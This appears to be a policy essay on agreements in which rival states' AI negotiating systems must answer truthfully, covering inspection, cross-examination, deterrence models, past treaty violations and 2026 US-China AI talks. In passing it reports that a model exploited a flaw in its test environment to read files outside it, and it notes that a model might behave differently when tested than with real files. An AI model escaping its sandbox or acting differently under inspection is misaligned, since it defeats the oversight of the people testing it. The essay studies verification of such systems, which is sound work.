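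A negotiating model that holds state secrets looks hard to verify for two reasons. A truthful model and a lying one run on the same chips and may differ only in their weights. Inspectors who examined a model trained on a ministry's files might also learn about codes, agents and war plans unrelated to the negotiations.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities. A truthfulness agreement does this, since it allows a state to own a system that can lie and forbids only lying in the channel. The drawback, they note, is that states can respond only after the damage is done. A truthfulness agreement has the further problem that the demander hears every statement but cannot tell whether it is true.

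The trade-off is also milder in one respect than it was for Britain, which wanted to hide how little it had. A responder whose system has truthfully said "four months" has already disclosed this. Inspectors who confirm the figure learn nothing new about the quantity, though they may still learn where the shells are, how old they are and how well the army guards them.

The design of the system can reduce the danger further. The two states could agree never to train a covered model on secret files. Inspectors would examine the model and test it with invented files. The ministry would load the real files only after the inspection, into a separate store that inspectors never see. A probe could still run during real talks if it stayed inside the sealed environment and sent out only an alarm. But the model might behave differently with real files than with invented ones, and nobody outside the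 ministry would know whether the real files were true.

### Training together and cross-examining

In the two-part 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, suggests that inspectors from several states could watch the code being written from the start and examine the training data. If nobody can tell from a finished model whether it is trustworthy, he says, the states could build the code and data together. Failing that, they could share a simple recipe, and each could train its own copy.

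In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, proposes that both sides retrain the model from the same data and confirm that they get the same weights. Shulman calls this too optimistic, because people have planted flaws even in open-source software. But he agrees that it helps, since each extra record of how a model was made is another place where a cheater might make a mistake.

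He also acknowledges that a state with better AI might refuse to share its model, since the model may be a large part of its bargaining power. And *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint technical work can leak sensitive information and give a hostile partner a chance to sabotage what the two sides build. Both problems would be smaller if the states started from an openly published model and worked together only on training it to be truthful. The resulting negotiator would be less capable, but a government might well accept that for factual questions about troops and shells.

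Shulman also suggests that the side with weaker AI could use it to cross-examine the stronger side's system. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so a weaker model might be able to get the truth from a stronger one by demanding evidence and consistency. Suppose the responder's system says that its army has enough shells for two years of war. The demander's system asks how many shells the army fires in a day of war, and the answer is 5,000. The army would then need 3.65 million shells. If satellite pictures show that the only factory makes about 20,000 a month, making that many would have taken about 15 years. The responder must then claim a foreign supplier or an old stockpile, and the demander can investigate either claim.

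Shulman says only that cross-examination might bridge the gap on some critical questions. It works best when the demander has an independent fact to start from, such as the factory's output. A ministry with time to prepare could produce false but consistent records, and an honest system would defend them sincerely. Each question also requires a truthful responder to reveal more information, so it may reasonably refuse to continue. But cross-examination requires no access to the model or the depots, so two states could start using it immediately.

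### Inspectors who stay

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left the gate to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile, and they did not need to see everything that happened inside the factory.

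For a negotiating system, the room that houses the certified machine is the equivalent of the gate. Resident inspectors could guard the room, approve each update and test the model without notice. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a similar role in AI laboratories, where inspectors would work beside the staff and could question them freely, as they do at nuclear plants and banks.

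AI companies already allow a small-scale version of this verification by letting outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test their systems. Outside testers can find problems that a company would rather not see. Anthropic reports that an external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. The company rated the incident low in severity but disclosed it.

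Such testing suggests that an organisation with valuable secrets can let outsiders examine its systems. It is weak evidence that a foreign ministry would do the same, because the companies' evaluators do not work for a rival state. A ministry would remember that some of the weapons inspectors in Iraq were spies.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would see everything and report only whether a state was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both states must trust the monitor's competence and impartiality. Inspectors from a neutral country could fill this role in the machine room, and could also visit depots without revealing their locations to the rival. The agreement would also need to let the inspected state redact any secret from a report, but not remove or delay a finding that its system, or the file behind it, was false.

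## Working out what cheating would pay

Inspectors will miss some false answers, so whether a state complies will depend partly on what it would gain by lying and what it would lose if caught. The valley example gives a figure for both.

### What a believed lie is worth

In that example, war would cost the responder between 0 and 0.4 of the valley's value. A demander that trusts the responder's system offers 0.5 minus the cost the system reports. If the true cost is 0.3, the responder gets 0.2 when its system reports truthfully and 0.5 when its system reports a cost of zero. The gain from this lie always equals the true cost of war, so it averages 0.2 and reaches 0.4 for the weakest responder.

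A responder that openly stays outside the agreement does less well, averaging only 0.1125 more than a truthful responder, because the demander ignores its claims. The same false claim is worth more inside the agreement, where the demander has a reason to believe it. Better verification catches more lies, but it also makes the demander more trusting, which raises the value of any lie that goes undetected.

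The weakest state has the most to gain from lying. A responder with a war cost of 0.02 can gain only 0.02 by claiming zero, while one with a war cost of 0.4 can raise its share from 0.1 to 0.5. A careful liar would probably claim something less suspicious than zero, but claiming 0.1 would still gain the weakest responder 0.3.

All of this comes out of the demander's share. If every responder claimed zero and every demander believed it, demanders would average 0.5, less than the 0.525 they get with no agreement.

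### When a state would comply

Suppose the two states face two disputes in each round and swap roles for the second. Each state's average payoff per round is 1 if both are truthful and 0.9375 if neither is. If a detected lie ends the agreement for good, the liar loses an average of 0.0625 in every later round.

Let $d$ be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. The later rounds together then have a weight of $d + d^2 + d^3 + \dots = d/(1-d)$. If $q$ is the chance of detection and $g$ is the gain from the lie, the state complies when

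$$q \times \frac{d}{1-d} \times 0.0625 \ge g.$$

| Gain from the lie | Chance of detection | Lowest $d$ that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2 (average)** | 100% | 0.76 |
| **0.4 (largest)** | 100% | 0.86 |
| **0.4 (largest)** | 50% | 0.93 |

The first threshold is too optimistic for most purposes. It applies to a government that must decide whether to build a lying system before it knows how weak it will be. A government that already knows its war cost can choose to lie only when lying benefits it, and at $d = 0.76$ half of all responders would still benefit.

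Whether real governments meet these thresholds depends on how often serious disputes arise. A government that discounts the future by 3% a year has a $d$ of 0.97 if rounds come annually, which is high enough for every row of the table. If rounds come once a decade, its $d$ is about 0.74, which is too low for any of them.

With $d = 0.8$ and a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss from lying is $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.0625 = 0.125$, so the responders with a war cost above 0.125, about 69% of them, would lie. Deterring the weakest responder requires another 0.275 of expected loss. Since the penalty applies only if the lie is detected, it has to be 0.55, more than half the valley. Few governments would agree to such a penalty in advance, and a government that had just lied would be unlikely to comply with it.

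The penalty can be much smaller if the agreement limits what a lie can win. If the victim can reopen the settlement and recover the 0.4, an added penalty of 0.15 is enough. The two states could also limit the demander to asking whether the responder's war cost is below 0.1, as in the earlier version of the example. A false "yes" would then raise the offer from 0.4 to 0.5, so no lie could gain more than 0.1. The agreement would still prevent war and save each state 0.0625 a round, so the expected loss of 0.125 would deter every responder without an added penalty.

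### Lies that come out too late

The calculation assumes that a lie is exposed before the next round. A successful lie about strength tends to take longer to expose, because it persuades the demander to settle and so prevents the war that would have tested it. The truth may emerge only in a later war or when someone opens the archives. Germany declared that its battleship Bismarck displaced 35,000 tons, but its true displacement was 41,700 tons. Britain did not fully accept that the declaration was false until 17 months after it had sunk the ship, according to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026).

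Lies are harder to deter when they take longer to come out. With $d = 0.9$ and certain detection, a liar loses about 0.56 in future gains if the lie comes out at once, which is enough to deter the largest lie. If it comes out five rounds later, the liar loses only 0.33, which is too little to deter the largest lie.

A single decisive lie is an even bigger problem, because repeated dealings can deter lying only if no round matters far more than the others. A patient state with a $d$ of 0.95 that is certain to be caught stands to lose 1.19, which deters the largest lie only in disputes worth up to about three times the usual prize. In a dispute worth ten times the usual prize, the weakest responder could gain 4 by lying. A government that expects to fall if it loses the valley may also give later rounds almost no weight. The liar may lose credibility with other states too, but that added loss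 is probably too small to matter in a fight for survival.

Coe and Vaynman derive a similar condition for secret arming. The chance of detection, multiplied by what the state would lose if the deal collapsed, must outweigh its temptation to build weapons. They also prove that more inspection can always rescue a deal if the inspections expose no secrets. But the proof assumes that arming is slow, with only a small chance of success in any one period, so inspectors have time to catch it. A lie benefits the liar as soon as the two sides settle. If arming succeeded immediately in their model, a higher chance of detection would not help.

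The two states could get some of that time back by settling in stages, so that part of the territory changes hands only after a judge has checked the figures behind the deal.

### How often to check

Checking every answer against the depots would be expensive. Game theorists study this kind of problem with inspection games, in which one player chooses whether to cheat, the other chooses whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice.

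Suppose the weakest responder gains 0.4 from an unchecked lie and loses 0.6 if a check exposes it. Each check reduces the demander's payoff by 0.02 but prevents a loss of 0.4 if the answer was false. The responder would always lie if the demander never checked, and would never lie if the demander always checked, which would make the checks a waste. The only stable outcome is for both to vary their behaviour, with the demander checking 40% of the time and the responder lying 5% of the time. At those rates, the responder does equally well by lying or being honest, and the demander does equally well by checking or not checking.

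Doubling the penalty to 1.2 would not reduce lying in this game, because the demander would check only 25% of answers and the responder would still lie 5% of the time. Cheaper checks would reduce lying. So would a binding promise to check slightly more than 40% of answers, because the responder would then lose on average by lying. The agreement should therefore set a minimum rate of checking instead of leaving the rate to each government, which will be tempted to save money after a few quiet years.

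### Three treaties that states broke

No truthfulness agreement has a track record, but three violations of arms treaties show how governments have weighed the risks of cheating. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

| Violation | Likely gain | Detection | Outcome |
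|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet biological weapons** (1972 convention) | Capacity to make thousands of tons of agents within a year | Full scale began to emerge in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect | Russia admitted it in 1992 but kept three military sites closed |
| **Krasnoyarsk radar** (1972 ABM Treaty) | An easier building site, and perhaps part of a national missile defence | 1983, a year or two after construction began | The Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle it |
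| **9M729 cruise missile** (1987 INF Treaty) | A land-based missile of a banned range | The United States raised it in 2013, 12 years after inspections ended | The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended in 2019 |

The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme in late 1971, months before it signed the convention banning them. The two superpowers had removed on-site inspection from Britain's draft of the convention, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The military gain was doubtful, since Soviet delivery systems could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska.

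The United States concluded that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had started at a Soviet weapons facility, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. But the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but later talks on access to the military sites failed. In 2005 the State Department was still accusing Russia of running an offensive programme, as Arms Control Today (2005) reported. It repeated the accusation in 2021 but did not raise it formally under the convention,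 according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article on the treaty's politics.

False suspicion may have contributed to this violation. The United States had given up its biological weapons, but Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists the American programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg adds that an American double agent had been passing the same false claim to Moscow until mid-1971, though nobody knows whether it influenced Soviet policy. Under a truthfulness agreement, a ruse outside the channel could likewise persuade a rival that the agreement has already failed.

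The radar at Krasnoyarsk would have been legal on the edge of Soviet territory, facing outward, but it stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports that most former Soviet officials say a legal site in the far north would have been too difficult and expensive to build on. The US Defense Department suspected that the site was chosen to help direct a nationwide missile defence. Soviet leaders expected the United States to find the radar, which had a building 270 feet tall, but they went ahead because they thought Washington would treat it as a minor technical breach. In the compliance condition, $q$ was close to 1 and the expected penalty was close to zero.

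They misjudged how long the United States would press the issue. The Soviet side said the radar tracked objects in space, then offered to stop building it if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain, then proposed turning it into an international space centre. The United States insisted on demolition for six years, although it never imposed a penalty specifically for the radar. Koch and colleagues attribute the Soviet decision to give up the radar mostly to this firmness and partly to Gorbachev's wish for better relations, while Dodge credits political change in Moscow. Stefanovich (2020) points to Moscow's fear that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty and build the missile defences it was planning. If so, the compliance condition worked as intended, though late, because the Soviet Union gave up a modest gain to protect an agreement it valued more.

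The United States and Russia never agreed on the facts about the 9M729 missile. The INF Treaty allowed tests of sea-launched and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. According to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019), the United States concluded that Russia had tested the 9M729 beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from a mobile one. Russia apparently replied that the long-range tests had used a different missile. The United States did not name the missile publicly until late 2017 and never showed Russia its evidence that the two were the same. Russia denied the accusations and made its own.

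Russia's motive is less certain. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) guesses that Russian generals wanted back what Gorbachev had given up. Russia kept its missile, but the treaty's collapse freed the United States to deploy its own. Dodge notes that Germany has since agreed to host such American missiles.

The most useful comparison for a truthfulness agreement is between the Soviet radar and the biological weapons program, because Gorbachev handled both at about the same time. He gave up the radar, which the other side could see, and went on denying the weapons program, which was hidden inside laboratories. A false answer about shells in closed depots is more like the hidden weapons program.

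### Whether cheating goes unpunished

Dodge argues that democracies are slow to call out violations and rarely punish them. A government that has promoted a treaty does not want to tell voters it failed, or to ask them for the extra defence spending that a violation may require. She quotes the American defence official Fred Iklé's warning that "detecting violations is not enough", because whether the violator gains depends on the consequences. When the Senate was considering New START, a treaty limiting nuclear warheads, the State Department said the United States could respond to Russian cheating by loading many more warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Russia later refused inspections and in 2023 suspended its participation, but the United States did not load the extra warheads.

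In the valley example, ending the agreement lowers both the victim's and the liar's payoffs by 0.0625 a round. The victim may therefore prefer to overlook a breach, and a liar that expects this has little reason to fear being caught. The example suggests that this applies to any government.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, think people often misunderstand the effects of violations. The ABM Treaty survived the Soviet Union's illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the superpowers signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. Other states kept the ban on chemical weapons after Syria used them. A treaty can also remain useful after one side has broken it. When Russia intervened in Ukraine in 2014, the United States relied on information from observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty, despite doubts about Russia's compliance with it.

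Both sides have a point, because Dodge mostly asks whether cheats suffered consequences, while Egel and Vaynman ask whether cooperation survived. The sceptics' evidence is also skewed towards failures. Koch and colleagues, who write for the same institute as Dodge, acknowledge that all four of their cases involve noncompliance, though they add that agreements nobody violated are rare.

The strength of the response also doesn't always match the seriousness of the breach. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the Krasnoyarsk radar had much military value, yet the United States pressed its complaint about it for six years. In 2007 Russia tested a multiple-warhead version of a missile that the 1991 START treaty limited to a single warhead. The test arguably broke the treaty and allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of extra warheads. The United States chose not to object, and the two sides agreed to tell the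 versions apart by a red box on the container.

Egel and Vaynman's optimism is harder to apply to truthfulness. A limit on missiles still holds numbers down if one side slightly exceeds it, but a truthful channel helps only while the demander believes what it hears. After a major lie, an agreement might remain formally in force but no longer prevent any wars.

### Mistakes and false accusations

Ending the agreement over every false statement would make lying more attractive, because a state has less to lose if it expects the agreement to collapse anyway. With $d = 0.9$ and certain detection, a state that tells the largest lie gains 0.4 but loses about 0.56. If there is also a 5% chance each round that an honest mistake ends the agreement, the loss falls to 0.37, which is less than the gain. A blameless error that the speaker corrects in time should therefore never end the agreement.

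False accusations do similar damage. A state that is about to become the responder and wants to hide its weakness could try to escape its duty to answer truthfully by accusing its rival of lying. An accusation alone should therefore suspend only reliance on the disputed answer. The accuser should have to identify the statement, say what it believes is true, and give the judge its evidence in confidence. This would avoid the vagueness of the INF dispute without exposing the accuser's spies to the accused. A state that keeps making accusations it cannot support should pay for the inquiries.

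An accused state also needs a way to clear itself without giving away other secrets. Under New START, the United States displayed B-1 bombers to Russian experts to show that they could carry only conventional weapons. The Moscow Times (2018) published a proposal to display the disputed Russian missile in a similar way, with its unrelated features hidden. A state accused of overstating its shell stocks could open a few depots chosen by the judge and cover everything except the shells.

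### Choosing a response

| Response | Effect on the liar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspension** | It stops receiving truthful answers | The victim loses as much as the liar |
| **Graduated penalties** | It pays in proportion to the lie | Someone has to make it pay |
| **Publication** | Other states trust it less and may learn that it is weak | The accuser may have to reveal its sources |
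| **Loss of certification** | Its system cannot use the channel until inspectors approve it again | An official who falsified the records can do the same for the next system |

In a one-sided suspension, the liar would have to answer truthfully for a round while the victim declined to answer. The victim would have a reason to enforce this, since in the payoff table it gets 1.1125 for that round and the liar gets 0.825. With $d = 0.8$, the liar would accept one such round to restore the agreement, but would abandon the agreement if the penalty lasted two. The threat deters only lies worth up to 0.14, and the victim would have to check the liar's answers closely.

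Graduated penalties can cover larger lies if each state deposits money with a neutral bank beforehand. The Iran nuclear deal used a related idea, as Egel and Vaynman explain. If Iran broke the terms, other parties could restore sanctions without leaving the deal, and Iran could regain relief by complying again.

Publishing a violation is harder to reverse. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center argued that once the United States had declared a material breach of the INF Treaty, it could not tolerate the violation for long without responding. That pressure to respond is useful when the evidence is strong but dangerous when it is weak, so the parties should publish only after a ruling. A system can lose its certification sooner, because inspectors can withdraw a faulty system without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

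A state should be able to withdraw completely, because otherwise it has no final threat against a persistent liar, but withdrawal should be its last resort. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, one speaker argued that it was easier to expose, counter and reverse Russia's violations inside the INF Treaty than outside it. The same would be true of a lie about shells, since a victim that leaves the agreement gives up its right to inspect the depots.

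## Negotiating the agreement

Penalties bind only states that sign, and in the valley example some states would lose by signing. Without compensation, a state gains only if it is the demander in at least about 39% of its disputes. A satisfied power that is the responder in four disputes out of five would lose an average of 0.055 of the prize per dispute, while its rival would gain 0.1175. A state that is always the responder would lose 0.1125, and its rival would gain 0.175. In both cases the two states together gain 0.0625, so the rival can compensate the losing state and still be better off. If one state is always the responder, any payment between 0.1125 and 0.175 of the prize per dispute leaves both states better off.

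Some governments would refuse for reasons that the payoffs don't include. Egel and Vaynman explain that in the early Cold War, Soviet leaders kept military sites secret partly because they thought openness to the West would make their own people doubt the Soviet system. A government that exaggerates its strength at home may likewise fear that a truthful answer will leak back to its own voters or generals. Such fears can fade. The Soviet view of secrecy shifted in the mid-1980s, which helped make intrusive inspections possible.

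### What could serve as payment

Money is easy to divide, but a government would struggle to defend paying a rival to tell the truth about its army. It may be better to compensate the rival through a rule for settling disputes. When the demander makes a final offer to a truthful responder, it keeps everything that peace saves, which averages 0.4 of the prize. If the agreement gave the responder a third of this saving, the responder would average 0.433 and the demander 0.567, compared with 0.4125 and 0.525 without an agreement. Any share between about 28% and 44% leaves both better off on average, so even a state that was always the responder would have a reason to sign.

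A responder whose war cost is above 0.25 would still do worse under the rule than by hiding its weakness, so states should agree on the rule before they know their position in the next dispute. The saving also depends on the demander's war cost, which the demander would like to understate, so its system would have to answer truthfully too.

States could also offer concessions on other military matters in exchange for truthfulness. Egel and Vaynman urge the United States to consider deals with unequal terms and to reconsider its refusal to negotiate over missile defence. A state that expects to be the responder might agree to be truthful in return for limits on a weapon it fears. Between the United States and China, the obvious concession would be access to advanced chips, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American negotiators have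 kept chip controls out of their AI talks.

Whatever a state is promised in return for truthfulness, it should receive it in instalments. A state that receives everything in advance can start lying the next day. If everything is due at the end, its rival may refuse to deliver once it has learned what it wanted.

### When one side has better AI

If one state is well ahead in AI, the weaker state can't check the leader's system, and the leader won't hand over its model. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman describes a similar problem. Someone deciding how to regulate OpenAI might ask ChatGPT, get an answer that favours OpenAI, and reasonably doubt it. He suggests that people would find advice easier to accept if systems built by opposing camps gave the same answer. The weaker state could give its own model the same records as the leader's model and compare the answers,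 although both models would repeat anything false in the records.

The two states could also exchange different kinds of access. The stronger state could keep its model closed and open more of its depots, since a rival that can count the shells has less need to understand the system that reported them. The weaker state could give access to its model, which is worth less, and to fewer depots. This works for physical facts but not for resolve, because inspectors cannot observe a government's willingness to fight. Unequal states should therefore begin with commitments about things that inspectors can count.

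More capable AI systems also ask better questions, and a strong one might work out a secret from fifty truthful, individually harmless answers. The agreement should limit both sides to the same number of questions and let each side see the list of subjects beforehand.

A state's promises are harder to make credible when its lead in AI is growing. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a penalty large enough to make a state keep its word today may matter little once AI has made that state far more powerful, and that its leaders or their aims may change. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

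All of this applies to truthfulness. A state whose AI can estimate its rival's shell stocks from satellite pictures and intercepted messages no longer needs the rival's answers, so it loses little if the agreement collapses. But Patell and Guest add that a commitment may not have to be permanent. A rival that expects to catch up may need reassurance only until it does, and one that is unsure how large the lead will become may need it only until that is clear. Unequal states might do better with a renewable five-year agreement than with a permanent one that neither finds credible.

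### Negotiating before there is trust

Two governments that do not believe each other can still negotiate an agreement meant to let them do so. Egel and Vaynman argue that arms control has never rested on blind trust, and that each side needs only to judge that the other sees some benefit in cooperating. If the demander can see for itself why the responder would want the deal, it does not have to believe the responder's ambassador.

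In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) goes further and argues that doubt can help rivals reach an agreement. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan met his advisers in a Miami hotel room to settle the American position on the INF Treaty. The advisers disagreed about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections meant for him. The two leaders signed the treaty that December, and Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably made it possible.

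Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes observers less sure of what they believed about it. States that expected the rival to cheat had no reason to sign an agreement. Once they are unsure, signing becomes worth the risk, but only with intensive verification. She calls this path "risking." States that expected cooperation had relied on informal understandings. When they become less sure, they hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as reports on their own activities.

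In a two-dispute round of the valley example, a truthful state gains 0.0625 if its rival is truthful too. If it believes a rival that always claims to have no war costs, it loses 0.1375 compared with having no agreement. Suppose inspections would prevent 80% of that loss but expose secrets, which would lower the state's payoff by 0.015.

| Believed chance that the rival will comply | Average gain without inspections | Average gain with inspections |
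|---|---|---|
| **10%** | −0.1175 | −0.0335 |
| **50%** | −0.0375 | 0.0025 |
| **70%** | 0.0025 | 0.0205 |
| **90%** | 0.0425 | 0.0385 |

A state that sees only a 10% chance that its rival will comply should refuse an agreement, with or without inspections. If a change of government in the rival state raises that estimate to 50%, an agreement with inspections becomes just worth signing. At 90%, the burden of inspections outweighs their benefit, but they become worthwhile if the estimate falls to 70%.

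Vaynman supports her argument with a new data set of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and with detailed case studies. The data set includes agreements that winners imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so not all of the agreements were voluntary. She also assumes, without arguing for it, that restraint can benefit both sides.

Her findings suggest that a designer should have a draft ready for the next change of leadership rather than wait for friendlier relations. They also suggest that bitter rivals will need the expensive version, with depot visits and resident inspectors. If Patell and Guest are right, however, the upheaval that creates the opportunity also makes the promise less reliable, because another change of leadership may follow.

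Rivals can reduce their doubts before they sign an agreement. Egel and Vaynman describe joint experiments in which the United States and the Soviet Union tried out tools for monitoring nuclear tests and changed their minds about what the tools could do. Two governments could similarly have their negotiating systems answer questions about an invented army, with inspectors from both sides present. Because the army is invented, a failure would reveal no secrets.

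### A treaty against concealment

Rivals have agreed before not to hide information from each other. A missile on a test flight radios measurements to the ground, and a rival that intercepts this telemetry can learn a good deal about the missile's size and performance. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, barred each side from encrypting telemetry when doing so impeded verification. The two sides disagreed about when encryption impeded verification, and Egel and Vaynman list Soviet encryption among violations of the treaty.

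The 1991 START treaty replaced this standard with a much more categorical rule. A state conducting a missile test could choose what to measure. With limited exceptions, it then had to broadcast everything it measured, without encrypting or jamming the signal, and hand over recordings afterward. A truthfulness agreement could similarly let each state choose in advance which subjects its system discusses, then require full answers on those subjects. It should also avoid clauses like the one in SALT II, which left each side to decide whether its own secrecy did any harm.

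The comparison has a limit. Doctoring a recording of a missile test would have been risky because the other side's antennas also picked up the test's signals, but a depot full of shells emits no signals to intercept.

New START, in force from 2011, reduced the exchange of telemetry to data on at most five launches a year. It was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the duty to share telemetry ended when it expired in February 2026. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, it said it would keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Simple factual notices can evidently outlast larger agreements, which is a reason to start with them.

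### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China have come closest to building a channel that a truthfulness commitment could cover. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*), but they signed nothing at that stage (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents, and the two governments held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

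Xi's state visit to Washington that month produced a written outcome, but each government published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each version announces a dialogue on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House version calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The Chinese version calls it AI, although the White House said the leaders had agreed on its term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

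Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, by mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

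Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the two countries compare how they test advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

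| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | Yes, in separate statements |
| **Incident channel** | For "SI" incidents | For AI incidents | Yes, in separate statements |
| **Military decisions** | No major operation without a human involved | AI should stay under human control | Announced orally by Bessent |

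The last row is based on a television interview that Bessent gave on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained by late November how the understanding would work. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions an intended "action plan" for the wider relationship. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

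None of these announcements includes a promise that the information either side sends will be true. They do suggest that a short promise between two governments might be more acceptable than a multilateral treaty. Trump objects to global rules, but his officials have negotiated a bilateral channel, and Bessent describes the military understanding as separate from the competition over AI.

Both governments' insistence on human control could cause trouble later, because an AI agent that refuses a minister's order to lie may seem out of control. The negotiators would have to present the refusal as obedience to an earlier decision by the state, and give ministers a lawful way to switch the system off.

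### From incidents to crises

The incident channel is the natural place to start negotiating, because a state that has had an accident wants its rival to believe that it was one. Suppose the responder's army uses an AI agent for cyber defence, and the agent breaks into the demander's power grid by mistake. The demander has less reason to retaliate if it trusts the responder's message that the break-in was an accident and that the agent has stopped. An ordinary assurance is weak evidence of this, because a state that had attacked on purpose would give the same one.

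| Step | What the systems state | What both sides must show first |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | What happened, when, and whether it is over | Named staff, an agreed definition of an incident, and successful test messages |
| **Agreed facts** | Answers on listed subjects, such as exercises, missile tests and troops near the border | Certified systems, sealed records, a working judge, and at least 100 checked statements from each side with no negligent falsehood |
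| **Crisis bargaining** | Military strength, war costs and current orders in a live dispute | Joint trials with fewer simulated wars, working depot checks, and a rule for sharing what peace saves |

At the incident stage, each government could promise in a single sentence that its messages will be true and that it will correct any error within 48 hours. An honest alert may still reveal a weakness in the sender's defences, so the systems should be free to say that they will not discuss the cause of an incident, provided that they never invent one.

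For the next stage, the two states should choose subjects that satellites or border posts can check. A clean record at this stage is useful, but even if all of 100 statements are true, the falsehood rate could still be about 3%, and a state may be saving its credibility for a bigger lie. Even if the earlier stages went well, the states should move on to crisis bargaining only after gathering separate evidence for it, including from simulated disputes in which each government uses the system it would use in a real one.

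A state that leaves should return to the previous stage, so that a quarrel over shell stocks does not also close the line for accidents. The 90-day notice period for removing a channel would also apply, and any open dispute would stay under the old rules until the two sides settled it. The judge should keep the right to open sealed records for some years afterwards, because a state might otherwise leave to avoid exposure.

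A state that gives notice of withdrawal when a dispute is about to begin still invites its rival to conclude that it is weak. This discourages opportunistic withdrawal, but it also harms a state that leaves for an innocent reason, such as a new government's dislike of treaties. Fixed terms would help, because a state could leave by declining to renew on a date that both sides had set years before.

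### Starting with allies or a neutral forum

Allies have less to fear from each other's inspectors, so they could test certified systems and judges without much risk. Vaynman also notes that allies can become enemies, and her account of hedging suggests that friendly states might want a lightly monitored agreement when one of them goes through political upheaval.

Egel and Vaynman point out that wider groups have made progress without every major power. The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, works without Russia. In their view, multilateral agreements suit problems where the danger could come from anywhere and compliance places little burden on most members. A common test of whether government AI systems are truthful might suit such an agreement. A neutral body could publish the test, certify systems and train judges before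 any pair of rivals needed them.

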